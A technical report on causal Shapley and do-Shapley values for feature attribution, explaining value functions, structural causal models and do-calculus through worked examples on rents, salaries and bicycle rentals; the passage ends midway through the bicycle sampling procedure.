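# Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values: attributing importance by intervention, and where it fails

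## Shapley values, value functions and interventions

A Shapley value is one contributor's share of a total that several contributors produced together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing joint gains fairly. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies players who form groups and earn something together. Machine-learning researchers later used the rule to explain predictions. They treat the features of a case, such as a patient's age or a flat's floor area, as the players and the model's prediction as the gain, and each feature gets a number for its contribution. This report focuses on two causal variants. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes causal Shapley values, which explain a model's prediction. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues,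 2022) proposes do-Shapley values, which explain an outcome in the world. Both keep Shapley's rule of division but change the function that assigns a value to each group of features.

### The Shapley formula

Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them: the features whose values one treats as known or fixed while averaging over the others. A value function $v$ assigns to each coalition a number $v(S)$, the expected prediction or outcome when one knows or fixes only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

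$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$ that lacked it. The fraction in front is the share of the $n!$ possible feature orders in which the members of $S$, and no other features, come before $i$. There are $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ such orders, because the members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and the features after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The weighted sum over coalitions therefore equals the plain average, over all orders, of the change in $v$ when $i$ is added to the features before it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) prints the two formulas one below the other for this reason.

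For example, a model might predict the monthly rent of a flat from its size and district, with invented values of $v(\varnothing) = 1{,}000$ euros, $v(\{\text{size}\}) = 1{,}600$, $v(\{\text{district}\}) = 1{,}200$ and $v(\{\text{size}, \text{district}\}) = 2{,}400$. If size comes first, it adds 600 and district adds the remaining 800. If district comes first, it adds 200 and size adds 1,200. The averages are 900 for size and 500 for district. Whichever feature comes second adds 600 more than it would have added first, and averaging over both orders splits that 600 equally between them.

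Four properties make the rule attractive, and no other rule has all four. Efficiency means the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, here $900 + 500 = 2{,}400 - 1{,}000$. The null-player property means a feature gets zero if adding it to a coalition never changes $v$. Symmetry means two features get equal shares if adding either one to any coalition containing neither changes $v$ by the same amount. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs, so the attributions for the average of two models are the average of their attributions.

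Heskes and colleagues point out that efficiency already holds within each single order, because the steps from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$ telescope. It therefore holds under any weighting of the orders. Symmetry, however, can fail when some orders count for more than others.

### The choice of value function

All four properties are relative to $v$, which the formula does not specify. One could imagine measuring a business's profit without one of its workers, but a trained model $f$ needs every input to return a number, so it has no prediction for a flat with a size but no district. Someone has to choose how to fill in the missing features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) takes its title from the fact that different choices can give different attributions for the same model and the same case. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential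 modelling choice" in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

Two choices dominate. The conditional value function averages the prediction over the missing features given what the known ones reveal about them:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The marginal value function draws the missing features $X_{\bar S}$ from their overall distribution, whatever the values in $S$ may be:

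$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the difference with a table of data. The conditional version keeps only the rows that match the case on the features in $S$ and averages the model's predictions over them. The marginal version keeps every row, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the case's values, and averages the predictions over the whole table.

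A small example shows how much the results can differ. Imagine 100 flats, 50 large and 50 small. Of the large flats, 40 are central; of the small ones, only 10 are. The model predicts 1,000 euros, plus 600 if the flat is central, and does not use size. The average prediction is 1,300 euros and the prediction for a large central flat is 1,600, so 300 euros must be divided between size and district. If only the district is known, the conditional and marginal averages are both 1,600. If only the size is known, the conditional average is $1{,}000 + 0.8 \times 600 = 1{,}480$, because four in five large flats are central, while the marginal average stays at 1,300.

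| Value function | $v(\{\text{size}\})$ | Share of size | Share of district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1,480 | 90 | 210 |
| Marginal | 1,300 | 0 | 300 |

If 25 of the 50 large flats and 25 of the 50 small ones had been central, the two rows would agree, because size and location would be independent. Sarpong and Commey note that, in general, the two value functions coincide only when the features are independent.

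The marginal row correctly describes the program, which doesn't use size. The conditional row reflects the fact that learning a flat is large gives good reason to expect a higher predicted rent. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) reports a view from the literature that marginal values are "true to the model", conditional values are "true to the data", and the choice between them depends on the application. It also reports the standing objection that marginal values, because they combine features without regard to correlation, can depend on how the model behaves for combinations that hardly ever occur, where it had little training data.

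Neither the marginal nor the conditional value function is enough for causal questions. Parafita and colleagues consider a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority, where age influences education and education influences seniority. Suppose the coalition contains only education, fixed at a university degree. The marginal version draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, so it ignores education's effect on seniority. The conditional version draws them from graduates, which captures that effect but also shifts the distribution of age, even though getting a degree doesn't change anyone's age. A causal value function should let seniority respond to the degree while leaving the distribution of age unchanged. Averaging over the dataset alone can't achieve this, because the dataset doesn't record which features influence which.

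### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model (SCM) supplies the missing information. In the definition that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses, it is a list of assignments, one for each variable,

$$X_i := f_i(P_i, U_i),$$

where $P_i$ is the set of direct causes, or parents, of $X_i$, and $U_i$ is a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. (Each $f_i$ here is a mechanism in the world, not the prediction model $f$.) The noise terms are independent of one another. Draw an arrow from each parent to its child and the result is the causal graph, which in the standard case contains no loops. Running the assignments from the top of the graph downwards generates a complete set of data, so an SCM fixes the joint distribution of its variables, and also how that distribution came about.

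*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 1995) contains a five-variable example that can illustrate nearly all the remaining vocabulary. The season influences whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

- Season is a confounder of rain and sprinkler, that is, a common cause of both. It makes them move together (or, here, in opposite directions) although neither affects the other.
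- Wet pavement is a mediator between the sprinkler and slipperiness: it lies on the causal path from one to the other and carries the effect.
- Wet pavement is also a collider on the path between rain and sprinkler, because both arrows point into it.

Conditioning on a collider creates an association between its causes where there was none. Within one season, for example, rain and sprinkler use are unrelated. But among wet pavements they are related, since if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a hospital example, known as Berkson's paradox, in which two independent diseases, either of which suffices for admission, become negatively correlated among hospital patients. Conditioning on a confounder removes an association, but because conditioning on a collider creates one, "controlling for everything" is poor advice.

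In Judea Pearl's notation, the do-operator represents setting a variable by force. To evaluate $do(X = x)$, one replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into $X$ and keeps the arrows out of it. To intervene on a coalition, one replaces the equations of all its members at once.

The sprinkler makes the contrast with observation concrete. Suppose that dry and wet seasons are equally long, that it rains on 10% of days in the dry season and 50% in the wet one, and that a timer has the sprinkler running on 60% of dry-season days and 20% of wet-season days. (The numbers are invented; the graph is that of Galles and Pearl.) Over the year it rains on 30% of days. Somebody who walks past and sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry, with probability $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$, and that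 the chance of rain is therefore only $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. Somebody who walks up and switches it on learns nothing about the season. The equation that tied the sprinkler to the season no longer applies, the two seasons keep their equal weights, and the chance of rain is still 30%:

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{on}) = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{on})) = 0.3.$$

Only the wetness of the pavement and its slipperiness respond to the switch, since they alone lie downstream of it.

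All of this depends on the graph, which is itself an assumption. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* treats whether an SCM fits reality as a separate and difficult question. Data can rule out some graphs but seldom identify a single one. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues note in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that with only two correlated variables, conditional independence tests cannot determine the direction of the arrow.

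### Causal and anti-causal prediction

A predictor can work whichever way the causal arrows run. The same paper gives the example of the correlation between storks and human birth rates. The number of storks may well help to predict births, but a politician who wanted more births would be wrong to breed storks. The causal relation between the features and the target will matter later. Prediction is causal when the features are causes of the target, and anti-causal when the target is a cause of the features. *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) illustrates the distinction with rain and a wet street, where predicting the wet street from the rain is causal and inferring the rain from the wet street is anti-causal.

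Schölkopf and colleagues argue that anti-causal tasks are everywhere in machine learning. Their example is handwritten digit recognition. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand that produces the image, so the label causes the pixels from which a program has to recover it. Much of medical diagnosis is also anti-causal. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) use the example of a patient whose diabetes raises their blood glucose, from which a doctor wants to infer the diabetes. Breakfast also raises blood glucose, but in their example it is neither a cause nor an effect of the disease. Real sets of features are often mixed in this way, so the terms "causal" and "anti-causal" fit single features better than whole tasks.

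### Two interventional value functions

Using the do-operator, we can define a value function that sets the features in $S$ by intervention and propagates the effects through the causal graph. In the salary example, fixing education would then change seniority but not age, as it should.

Many authors and software packages already use "interventional" for the marginal value function. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), for instance, does so and describes that function as the most common one. Heskes and colleagues trace the usage to an argument by Dominik Janzing and coauthors, who distinguish a feature in the world from an input to a program. Typing a different education level into the program changes none of its other inputs, so intervening on the inputs in $S$ leaves the distribution of the remaining inputs unchanged, and the interventional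 average equals the marginal one. This holds for program inputs but not for employees, whose other features can change when their education does, so "marginal" is the less misleading name.

For interventions on the features themselves, the literature contains two value functions that look almost the same:

$$v_f(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)], \qquad v_Y(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

The left value function, from Heskes and colleagues, is the model's average prediction when one intervenes on $S$ and lets the other features take whatever values follow. The right one, from Jung and colleagues, is the average of the actual outcome $Y$ under the same intervention, and it involves no prediction model. By efficiency, the Shapley values from the left function add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$ and those from the right to $E[Y \mid do(X = x)] - E[Y]$.

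Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values have the same equation if $Y$ is the model's output. Their equations also agree if every feature lies upstream of $Y$, no unmeasured variable confounds the features with $Y$, and the model has learned $E[Y \mid X]$ exactly. Outside such cases they can differ, because a prediction is always an effect of the features that go into it, and the thing predicted need not be. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats the two as one proposal, and Jung and colleagues write that the earlier paper had "proposed the same equation" for models that one can run at will. The difference shows up in a program that forecasts the weather from a barometer. Pushing the needle up by hand makes the program forecast better weather but doesn't change the weather. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) writes the same example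 as $P(X \mid do(Y = y)) = P(X)$, where $X$ is the weather and $Y$ is the reading. The barometer can therefore earn credit for the forecast under $v_f$ but none for the weather under $v_Y$.

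## How intervention removes association from the attribution

In the salary example of Parafita and colleagues, a degree is evidence of an employee's age but does not change it. An appendix to the paper turns the example into equations. With these one can calculate how much of education's value comes from what a degree does, and how much from what it reveals. All four variables are binary. If 1 stands for an older employee, a graduate, a senior post and a high salary, the equations are

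$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{older}) &= 0.25\\
P(\text{graduate}) &= 0.25 + 0.5\,\text{age}\\
P(\text{senior}) &= 0.1 + 0.25\,\text{age} + 0.5\,\text{education}\\
P(\text{high salary}) &= 0.1 + 0.5\,\text{education} + 0.3\,\text{seniority}.
\end{aligned}$$

Age affects seniority directly and also through education, but it affects salary only through the other two.

Three in four older employees have degrees, compared with one in four younger ones. Since there are three times as many younger employees, half of all graduates are older. Observing a degree therefore raises the probability that an employee is older from 0.25 to 0.5, while intervening to give the employee a degree leaves it at 0.25. This difference affects seniority and, through it, salary. The table gives the value of the coalition that contains only education, for an employee with a degree. The model being explained is the last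 equation, which Parafita and colleagues used in place of a trained model.

| Value function | P(older) | P(senior) | $v(\{\text{education}\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.705 |
| Interventional | 0.25 | 0.6625 | 0.799 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.818 |

The marginal row keeps the chance of a senior post at the workforce average, as if degrees had no bearing on promotion. The conditional row sets this chance slightly too high, by including 0.0625 that is there only because graduates tend to be older. In the graph, this excess comes from the path education ← age → seniority → salary. It is called a back-door path because it leaves education through an arrow that points into education. The path carries association but no influence of education on anything. The intervention breaks it by deleting the arrow from age to education.

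### The three rules of do-calculus

To calculate the interventional row without an experiment, one has to rewrite an expression that contains a do-operator using only ordinary probabilities. Do-calculus is a set of three rules for doing this. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) states them for any causal graph without loops.

The rules rely on a graphical test of independence called d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain on that path, such as $B$ in $A \to B \to C$, or the common cause in a fork, such as $B$ in $A \leftarrow B \to C$. It also blocks the path if the path contains a collider, such as $B$ in $A \to B \leftarrow C$, and the set includes neither the collider nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are d-separated, and therefore independent, given the set.

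For disjoint sets of variables $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $W$, the rules are these:

1. *Dropping an observation.* $P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w)$ if $X$ and $W$ separate $Y$ from $Z$ in the graph without the arrows into $X$.
2. *Exchanging an action for an observation.* $P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), z, w)$ if $X$ and $W$ separate $Y$ from $Z$ in the graph without the arrows into $X$ and the arrows out of $Z$.
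3. *Dropping an action.* $P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w)$ if $X$ and $W$ separate $Y$ from $Z$ in the graph without the arrows into $X$ and the arrows into those members of $Z$ that are not ancestors of $W$ (once the arrows into $X$ are gone).

With a single intervention and no observations, the last two become much simpler. Rule 2 allows $P(y \mid do(z)) = P(y \mid z)$ if deleting the arrows *out of* $Z$ disconnects it from $Y$, because then all the association between the two came from $Z$'s own influence. Rule 3 allows $P(y \mid do(z)) = P(y)$ if deleting the arrows *into* $Z$ disconnects it from $Y$, because then $Z$ has no influence on $Y$ at all. (An unconditioned collider counts as a disconnection in both cases.)

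The salary example needs both. Write $a$, $e$ and $s$ for age, education and seniority. Splitting the population by age gives

$$P(s \mid do(e)) = \sum_a P(s \mid do(e), a)\,P(a \mid do(e)) = \sum_a P(s \mid e, a)\,P(a).$$

Rule 2 turns $do(e)$ into $e$ in the first factor, since age blocks the only back-door path from education to seniority. Rule 3 removes $do(e)$ from the second, since education does not influence age. The ordinary conditional probability has the same first factor but $P(a \mid e)$ as its second, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.6625 and 0.725. Rule 1 reduces $P(y \mid do(e), s, a)$ to $P(y \mid do(e), s)$, since age gives no further information about salary once education and seniority are known.

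Pearl reports that two proofs from 2006 showed that the rules of do-calculus are complete for causal effects. If no sequence of these rules removes the do-operator, no other method can compute the effect from observational data and the graph alone.

### Four structures behind one correlation

Heskes and colleagues isolate the role of the graph with a case that has only two features. Both have mean zero, and observing the first shifts the expected value of the second:

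$$E[X_2 \mid x_1] = \alpha x_1.$$

The model happens to ignore the first feature, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = \beta x_2$. Four causal structures could have produced the same joint distribution of the two features:

- In the chain, $X_1 \to X_2$. The first feature might be the season and the second the temperature, in a model that predicts bicycle rentals.
- In the fork, $X_2 \to X_1$. Now the second feature is the season and the first the temperature, and the model predicts how full a hotel will be. (The fork consists of the season's two arrows, one to the temperature and one to the hotel.)
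- In the confounder structure, a hidden variable $Z$ causes both features and neither affects the other. Obesity and sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, might share a genetic cause. The model predicts hours of sleep.
- In the cycle, obesity and sleep apnea each make the other worse.

Because the model reads only $X_2$, three of the four coalition values are the same whatever the structure and whatever the value function. With no features known, $v(\varnothing) = \beta E[X_2] = 0$. With the second feature known, alone or together with the first, the value is $\beta x_2$. That leaves $v(\{1\})$, the prediction one expects when only the first feature is known or fixed. The Shapley formula for two features then gives

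$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - 0\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\beta x_2 - \beta x_2\bigr] = \tfrac12 v(\{1\}), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta x_2 - \tfrac12 v(\{1\}).$$

For conditional Shapley values, $v(\{1\}) = \beta E[X_2 \mid x_1] = \alpha\beta x_1$, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ in all four structures. For marginal values, $v(\{1\}) = \beta E[X_2] = 0$, so $\phi_1 = 0$ in all four. Both methods depend only on the observed distribution, which the four structures share, so more data would not help either method distinguish them.

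Causal Shapley values use $v(\{1\}) = \beta E[X_2 \mid do(x_1)]$, which depends on the causal graph. In the chain, deleting the arrow out of $X_1$ disconnects the two features, so rule 2 applies and the do-expectation equals the observed conditional $\alpha x_1$. For example, setting the season to July would make the weather as warm as it is on the July days in the data. In the fork, deleting the arrow into $X_1$ disconnects the features, so rule 3 applies and the do-expectation equals the marginal mean, zero. Heating the air around the hotel, for instance, would not change the season. For an intervention on $X_2$, rule 3 applies in the chain and rule 2 in the fork.

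With the hidden confounder, rule 2 does not apply to either feature, because deleting the arrows out of a feature leaves the path through $Z$ in place. Rule 3 applies to both, because intervening on a feature cuts its only link to $Z$, so both do-expectations are marginal means.

| Structure | $E[X_2 \mid do(x_1)]$ | $E[X_1 \mid do(x_2)]$ | Causal $\phi_1$ | Causal $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
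| Chain | $E[X_2 \mid x_1]$, rule 2 | $E[X_1]$, rule 3 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| Fork | $E[X_2]$, rule 3 | $E[X_1 \mid x_2]$, rule 2 | 0 | $\beta x_2$ |
| Confounder | $E[X_2]$, rule 3 | $E[X_1]$, rule 3 | 0 | $\beta x_2$ |
| Cycle | $E[X_2 \mid x_1]$, at equilibrium | $E[X_1 \mid x_2]$, at equilibrium | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\beta x_2 - \tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

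Let $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. The prediction is 6, and the average prediction is 0. Under every structure, conditional values give 1 to the first feature and 5 to the second, while marginal values give 0 and 6. Causal values give 1 and 5 for the chain and the cycle, and 0 and 6 for the fork and the confounder. All four structures fit the data equally well, so whether the first feature's causal value is 1 or 0 depends on which graph the analyst assumes.

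The confounder case also relies on obesity having no effect on apnea. If the two had a hidden common cause and obesity also worsened apnea, neither deletion would disconnect them, so neither rule would apply. *Causal Inference from Graphical Models — II* (Lauritzen, 2013) uses this structure, with a treatment and a response, as the standard example of an effect that observational data cannot identify. Measuring the common cause would solve the problem, as measuring age does in the salary example.

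### Why the cycle needs an extra assumption

Heskes and colleagues apply rule 2 to the cycle as well, but the rule's condition doesn't hold there. Deleting the arrow from obesity to apnea leaves the arrow from apnea to obesity, which still connects the two. Their supplement uses a version of the rules for graphs with loops, from Forré and Mooij's *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019), but the condition fails in that version too. It adds a node $I$ for the decision to intervene, with an arrow into $X_1$, and rule 2 then requires that $X_1$ separate $I$ from $X_2$. Under Forré and Mooij's criterion, however, conditioning on a variable does not block a path that continues to another variable in the same loop, so the path $I \to X_1 \to X_2$ stays open.

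The entry in the table is still correct if the loop stands for a process that has settled into equilibrium. *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations* (Lauritzen and Richardson, 2002) developed this interpretation, and Heskes and colleagues adopt it when they extend their method to larger graphs. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) restates it as two nested processes. The outer one works like an ordinary SCM whose variables are groups of features. Inside each group, a dynamic process runs until the distribution stops changing.

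One can picture obesity and apnea being updated in turn, each drawn at random from its distribution given the current value of the other. If somebody holds obesity at $x_1$, apnea is still drawn from its distribution given $x_1$, so intervening has the same result as observing. Lauritzen's lecture derives the general result for symmetric interactions, with ferromagnetism as the physical example. The joint distribution is a product of factors, one for each group of interacting variables. Holding some variables fixed in these factors and rescaling gives the ordinary conditional distribution. Green (2001), in *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, called this relationship between intervention and conditioning central to their thesis.

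Two opposite arrows do not guarantee it. Suppose instead that the loop stands for a pair of simultaneous equations,

$$X_1 = cX_2 + U_1, \qquad X_2 = cX_1 + U_2,$$

with independent noise terms of equal variance. Solving them gives an observed slope of $2c/(1 + c^2)$ for $X_2$ on $X_1$, which equals 0.5 when $c$ is about 0.27. An intervention on $X_1$ deletes the first equation, and the slope that remains is $c$ itself. With the same numbers as before, the causal value of the first feature would be about 0.54 instead of 1, because part of the observed correlation comes from apnea's effect on obesity.

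### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can change a prediction in two ways: the model reads it, or it influences other features that the model reads. Heskes and colleagues separate the two within each feature order. Let $S$ be the features before $i$ in the order and $R$ those after it. The contribution of $i$ is the change in the value function when $i$ joins $S$,

$$\phi_i(\text{order}) = E[f(X_R, x_{S \cup i}) \mid do(x_{S \cup i})] - E[f(X_{R \cup i}, x_S) \mid do(x_S)].$$

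To split it, they insert a hybrid term in which the model receives the value $x_i$ as an input, while the features in $R$ keep the distribution they had before the intervention on $i$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= E[f(X_R, x_{S \cup i}) \mid do(x_S)] - E[f(X_{R \cup i}, x_S) \mid do(x_S)],\\
\text{indirect} &= E[f(X_R, x_{S \cup i}) \mid do(x_{S \cup i})] - E[f(X_R, x_{S \cup i}) \mid do(x_S)].
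\end{aligned}$$

The hybrid term cancels in the sum. Averaging each part over the orders then splits the Shapley value itself.

The direct part resembles Pearl's natural direct effect, the effect of a cause on an outcome when the intermediate variable stays at the level it had before the change. In the real world, that is a counterfactual quantity, and identifying it requires stricter conditions than identifying the effect of an ordinary intervention. The split of Heskes and colleagues avoids this difficulty because $f$ is a program, and anyone can give it a new $x_i$ while keeping the other inputs fixed.

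In the chain with the numbers above, the parts are:

| Order | $\phi_1$ direct | $\phi_1$ indirect | $\phi_2$ direct | $\phi_2$ indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ first | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| $X_2$ first | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

When season comes first, it raises the expected temperature from 0 to 1 and the prediction by 2. Temperature then adds the remaining 4. When temperature comes first, it adds the full 6, and season can no longer change any input the model uses. Season's credit is therefore entirely an indirect effect. Asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders with causes before effects, would use only the order with season first. Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use should get such credit.

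In the fork and the confounder structure, both orders give the direct effect of 6 to the second feature and nothing to the first. If we apply the same split to conditional Shapley values, replacing each intervention with an observation, the first feature gets an "indirect effect" of 1 even in the fork, where temperature has no causal path to the hotel forecast. Marginal values have no indirect part in any structure, because fixing the coalition's features never changes the distribution of the remaining features.

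### Models that use both features

A model that ignores the first feature hides one difference. In the chain, causal and conditional values both came to 1 and 5, which might suggest that conditioning is harmless when there is no confounder. The supplement by Heskes and colleagues treats the more general model $f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, in which each feature's contribution within an order is

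$$\phi_i = \beta_i\bigl(x_i - E[X_i \mid do(x_S)]\bigr) + \sum_{k \in R} \beta_k\bigl(E[X_k \mid do(x_{S \cup i})] - E[X_k \mid do(x_S)]\bigr).$$

The first term is the direct effect and the sum is the indirect effect. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the two features have equal variances, so that $E[X_1 \mid x_2] = 0.5x_2$ too. With the same feature values as before, the prediction is 8.

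| Structure | $E[X_2 \mid do(x_1)]$ | $E[X_1 \mid do(x_2)]$ | Causal $\phi_1$ | Causal $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fork | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 6.75 |
| Confounder | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Cycle (equilibrium) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.75 |

Causal Shapley values now differ for every structure. Conditional values are 2.25 and 5.75 for all of them, the same as the causal values in the cycle, because observing either feature gives information about the other. In the chain, this moves 0.75 from season to temperature. A warm day suggests summer, so when temperature comes first in the order, some of the credit for the season's own term in the model goes to temperature. Intervening on temperature gives no information about the season, so the 0.75 returns to season.

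### What intervention removes and what it keeps

Intervening on the features in a coalition therefore removes two kinds of association between them and the features outside it. The first comes from common causes, measured or hidden, such as the link that age creates between education and seniority. The second runs from an effect back to its cause, as from temperature to season. It includes the association that arises from conditioning on a collider, because intervening on the collider deletes the arrows from its causes and gives no information about them. Influence along the arrows remains, whether direct or indirect.

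However, features outside the coalition keep any dependence the intervention did not disturb, even if neither feature causes the other. If a hidden cause links two of these features, they still vary together when we average over them. Age and education likewise remain correlated when the coalition contains only seniority.

Back in the salary example, take a younger graduate in a senior post. The model gives this employee a 0.9 chance of a high salary, against an average of 0.3925. From the equations of Parafita and colleagues one can calculate how the three value functions divide the difference of 0.5075:

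| Value function | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.313 | 0.195 |
| Conditional | −0.049 | 0.297 | 0.259 |
| Interventional | −0.047 | 0.394 | 0.161 |

The last two rows differ most on seniority. About 78% of employees in senior posts have degrees, against 37.5% of the workforce, so a senior post is strong evidence of a degree. The conditional row therefore credits seniority with part of what the degree contributes to salary. Promoting someone doesn't give them a degree, so the interventional row assigns that part to education, along with some credit for making a senior post more likely. Age gets a small negative share because younger employees are less likely to get a degree or a senior post. The marginal row leaves out this effect because salary doesn't depend on age directly.

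Parafita and colleagues ran the comparison by simulation for all eight combinations of the three features, repeating it 30 times. They found that conditional values were closer overall than marginal values to the interventional ones, and explained this by the coalitions for which the conditional and interventional value functions agree. For this employee, however, the marginal values are slightly closer. How much association distorts an attribution therefore depends on the case as well as on the graph.

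## Causal Shapley values for a model's prediction: the method of Heskes et al.

The interventional values in the salary example came from known equations. With real data nobody has such equations, and few analysts could draw the complete causal graph. Even a complete graph would not always be enough, because hidden confounders can make some effects unidentifiable. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask for less. The user of their method supplies four things:

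- a trained model $f$, which the method only has to run;
- a training set, from which to estimate how the features are distributed;
- a partial causal order, which sorts the features into groups, with causes before effects;
- for each group of two or more features, a decision about why they depend on each other: because of a hidden common cause, or because they influence each other.

Their main application predicts how many bicycles people rent per day in Washington, D.C., from seven features. The feature *trend* counts the days since January 2011. The features *cosyear* and *sinyear* are the cosine and sine of the date's position in the year, so together they locate a day on the annual cycle, much as two coordinates locate the tip of a clock hand. The other four are temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity. Heskes and colleagues used the order

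$$\{\text{trend}\} \to \{\text{cosyear}, \text{sinyear}\} \to \{\text{temperature}, \text{felt temperature}, \text{wind speed}, \text{humidity}\}.$$

Heskes et al. treated the variables in the season group as confounded and those in the weather group as influencing one another. Season clearly affects weather, but they had "no clue" how to represent the relations among the weather variables.

### From a partial order to a chain graph

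A chain graph is a causal graph with two kinds of edges. Undirected edges link all the features within a group, and arrows run from the features in each group to those in later groups. The groups, or chain components, then play the part that single variables play in an ordinary causal graph. The joint distribution is a product with one factor per group, which for the bicycles is

$$P(\text{trend}) \times P(\text{cosyear}, \text{sinyear} \mid \text{trend}) \times P(\text{weather} \mid \text{trend}, \text{cosyear}, \text{sinyear}).$$

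Because each group may depend on everything before it, this factorization is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any data and any order, so the training data cannot reveal a mistake in the order.

### The interventional formula

Suppose first that every group contains a single feature and there are no hidden confounders. The joint distribution then has one factor per feature. To intervene on a coalition $S$, one deletes the factors of the features in $S$, because their usual causes no longer determine them. The remaining factors stay as they were, with the fixed values filled in wherever a member of $S$ is a parent:

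$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \in \bar S} P(X_j \mid X_{pa(j) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(j) \cap S}).$$

Capital letters stand for features that still vary, small letters for fixed values, and $pa(j)$ for the parents of $j$.

Theorem 1 of Heskes and colleagues extends this to groups. Write $\tau$ for a group, $pa(\tau)$ for its parents in earlier groups, $\mathcal C$ for the set of confounded groups and $\mathcal M$ for the set of mutually influencing ones. Then

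$$\begin{aligned}
P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) ={}& \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal C} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(\tau) \cap S})\\
&\times \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal M} P(X_{\tau \cap \bar S} \mid X_{pa(\tau) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(\tau) \cap S},\, x_{\tau \cap S}).
\end{aligned}$$

The two products differ only in the last term, $x_{\tau \cap S}$. Every missing feature responds to the earlier groups and ignores the later ones. It responds to fixed features in its own group if the members influence each other, and ignores them if a hidden cause produced their correlation. (A group with one member can go in either product.)

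The proof applies the rules of do-calculus to one group at a time. Rule 1 reduces the observed variables to the group's parents. Rule 3 removes interventions on later groups, which cannot influence this one, and rule 2 turns interventions on the parents into observations. If the group is confounded, rule 3 also removes the remaining interventions, which are those inside the group. If its variables influence each other, Heskes and colleagues use rule 2 to turn these interventions into observations. This requires interpreting the cycle as an equilibrium, as in the example of obesity and sleep apnea.

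Every term on the right is an ordinary conditional distribution, so using a chain graph removes the identifiability problem. But it also restricts which causal structures the user can express. A hidden cause may link features within a group but not across groups. Suppose that ambition, which nobody measured, leads people both to take a degree and to seek promotion. If education and seniority are in successive groups, the formula treats the whole association between them as an effect of education. Putting them in one confounded group removes both the false part of that effect and the real part.

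### Sampling the missing features

To compute $v(S)$, the algorithm completes the data row many times, running through the groups in causal order, and averages the model's predictions. Take the coalition of cosyear and temperature, with both fixed at their values on the day to be explained. One pass has three steps:

1. Draw trend from its overall distribution. Both fixed features lie downstream of it, so neither has any influence on the draw.
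2. Draw sinyear given the trend value from step 1. The fixed cosyear belongs to the same group, but the group is confounded, so the draw ignores it.
3. Draw felt temperature, wind speed and humidity together, given trend, the fixed cosyear, the drawn sinyear and the fixed temperature. This group is mutually influencing, so the temperature counts.

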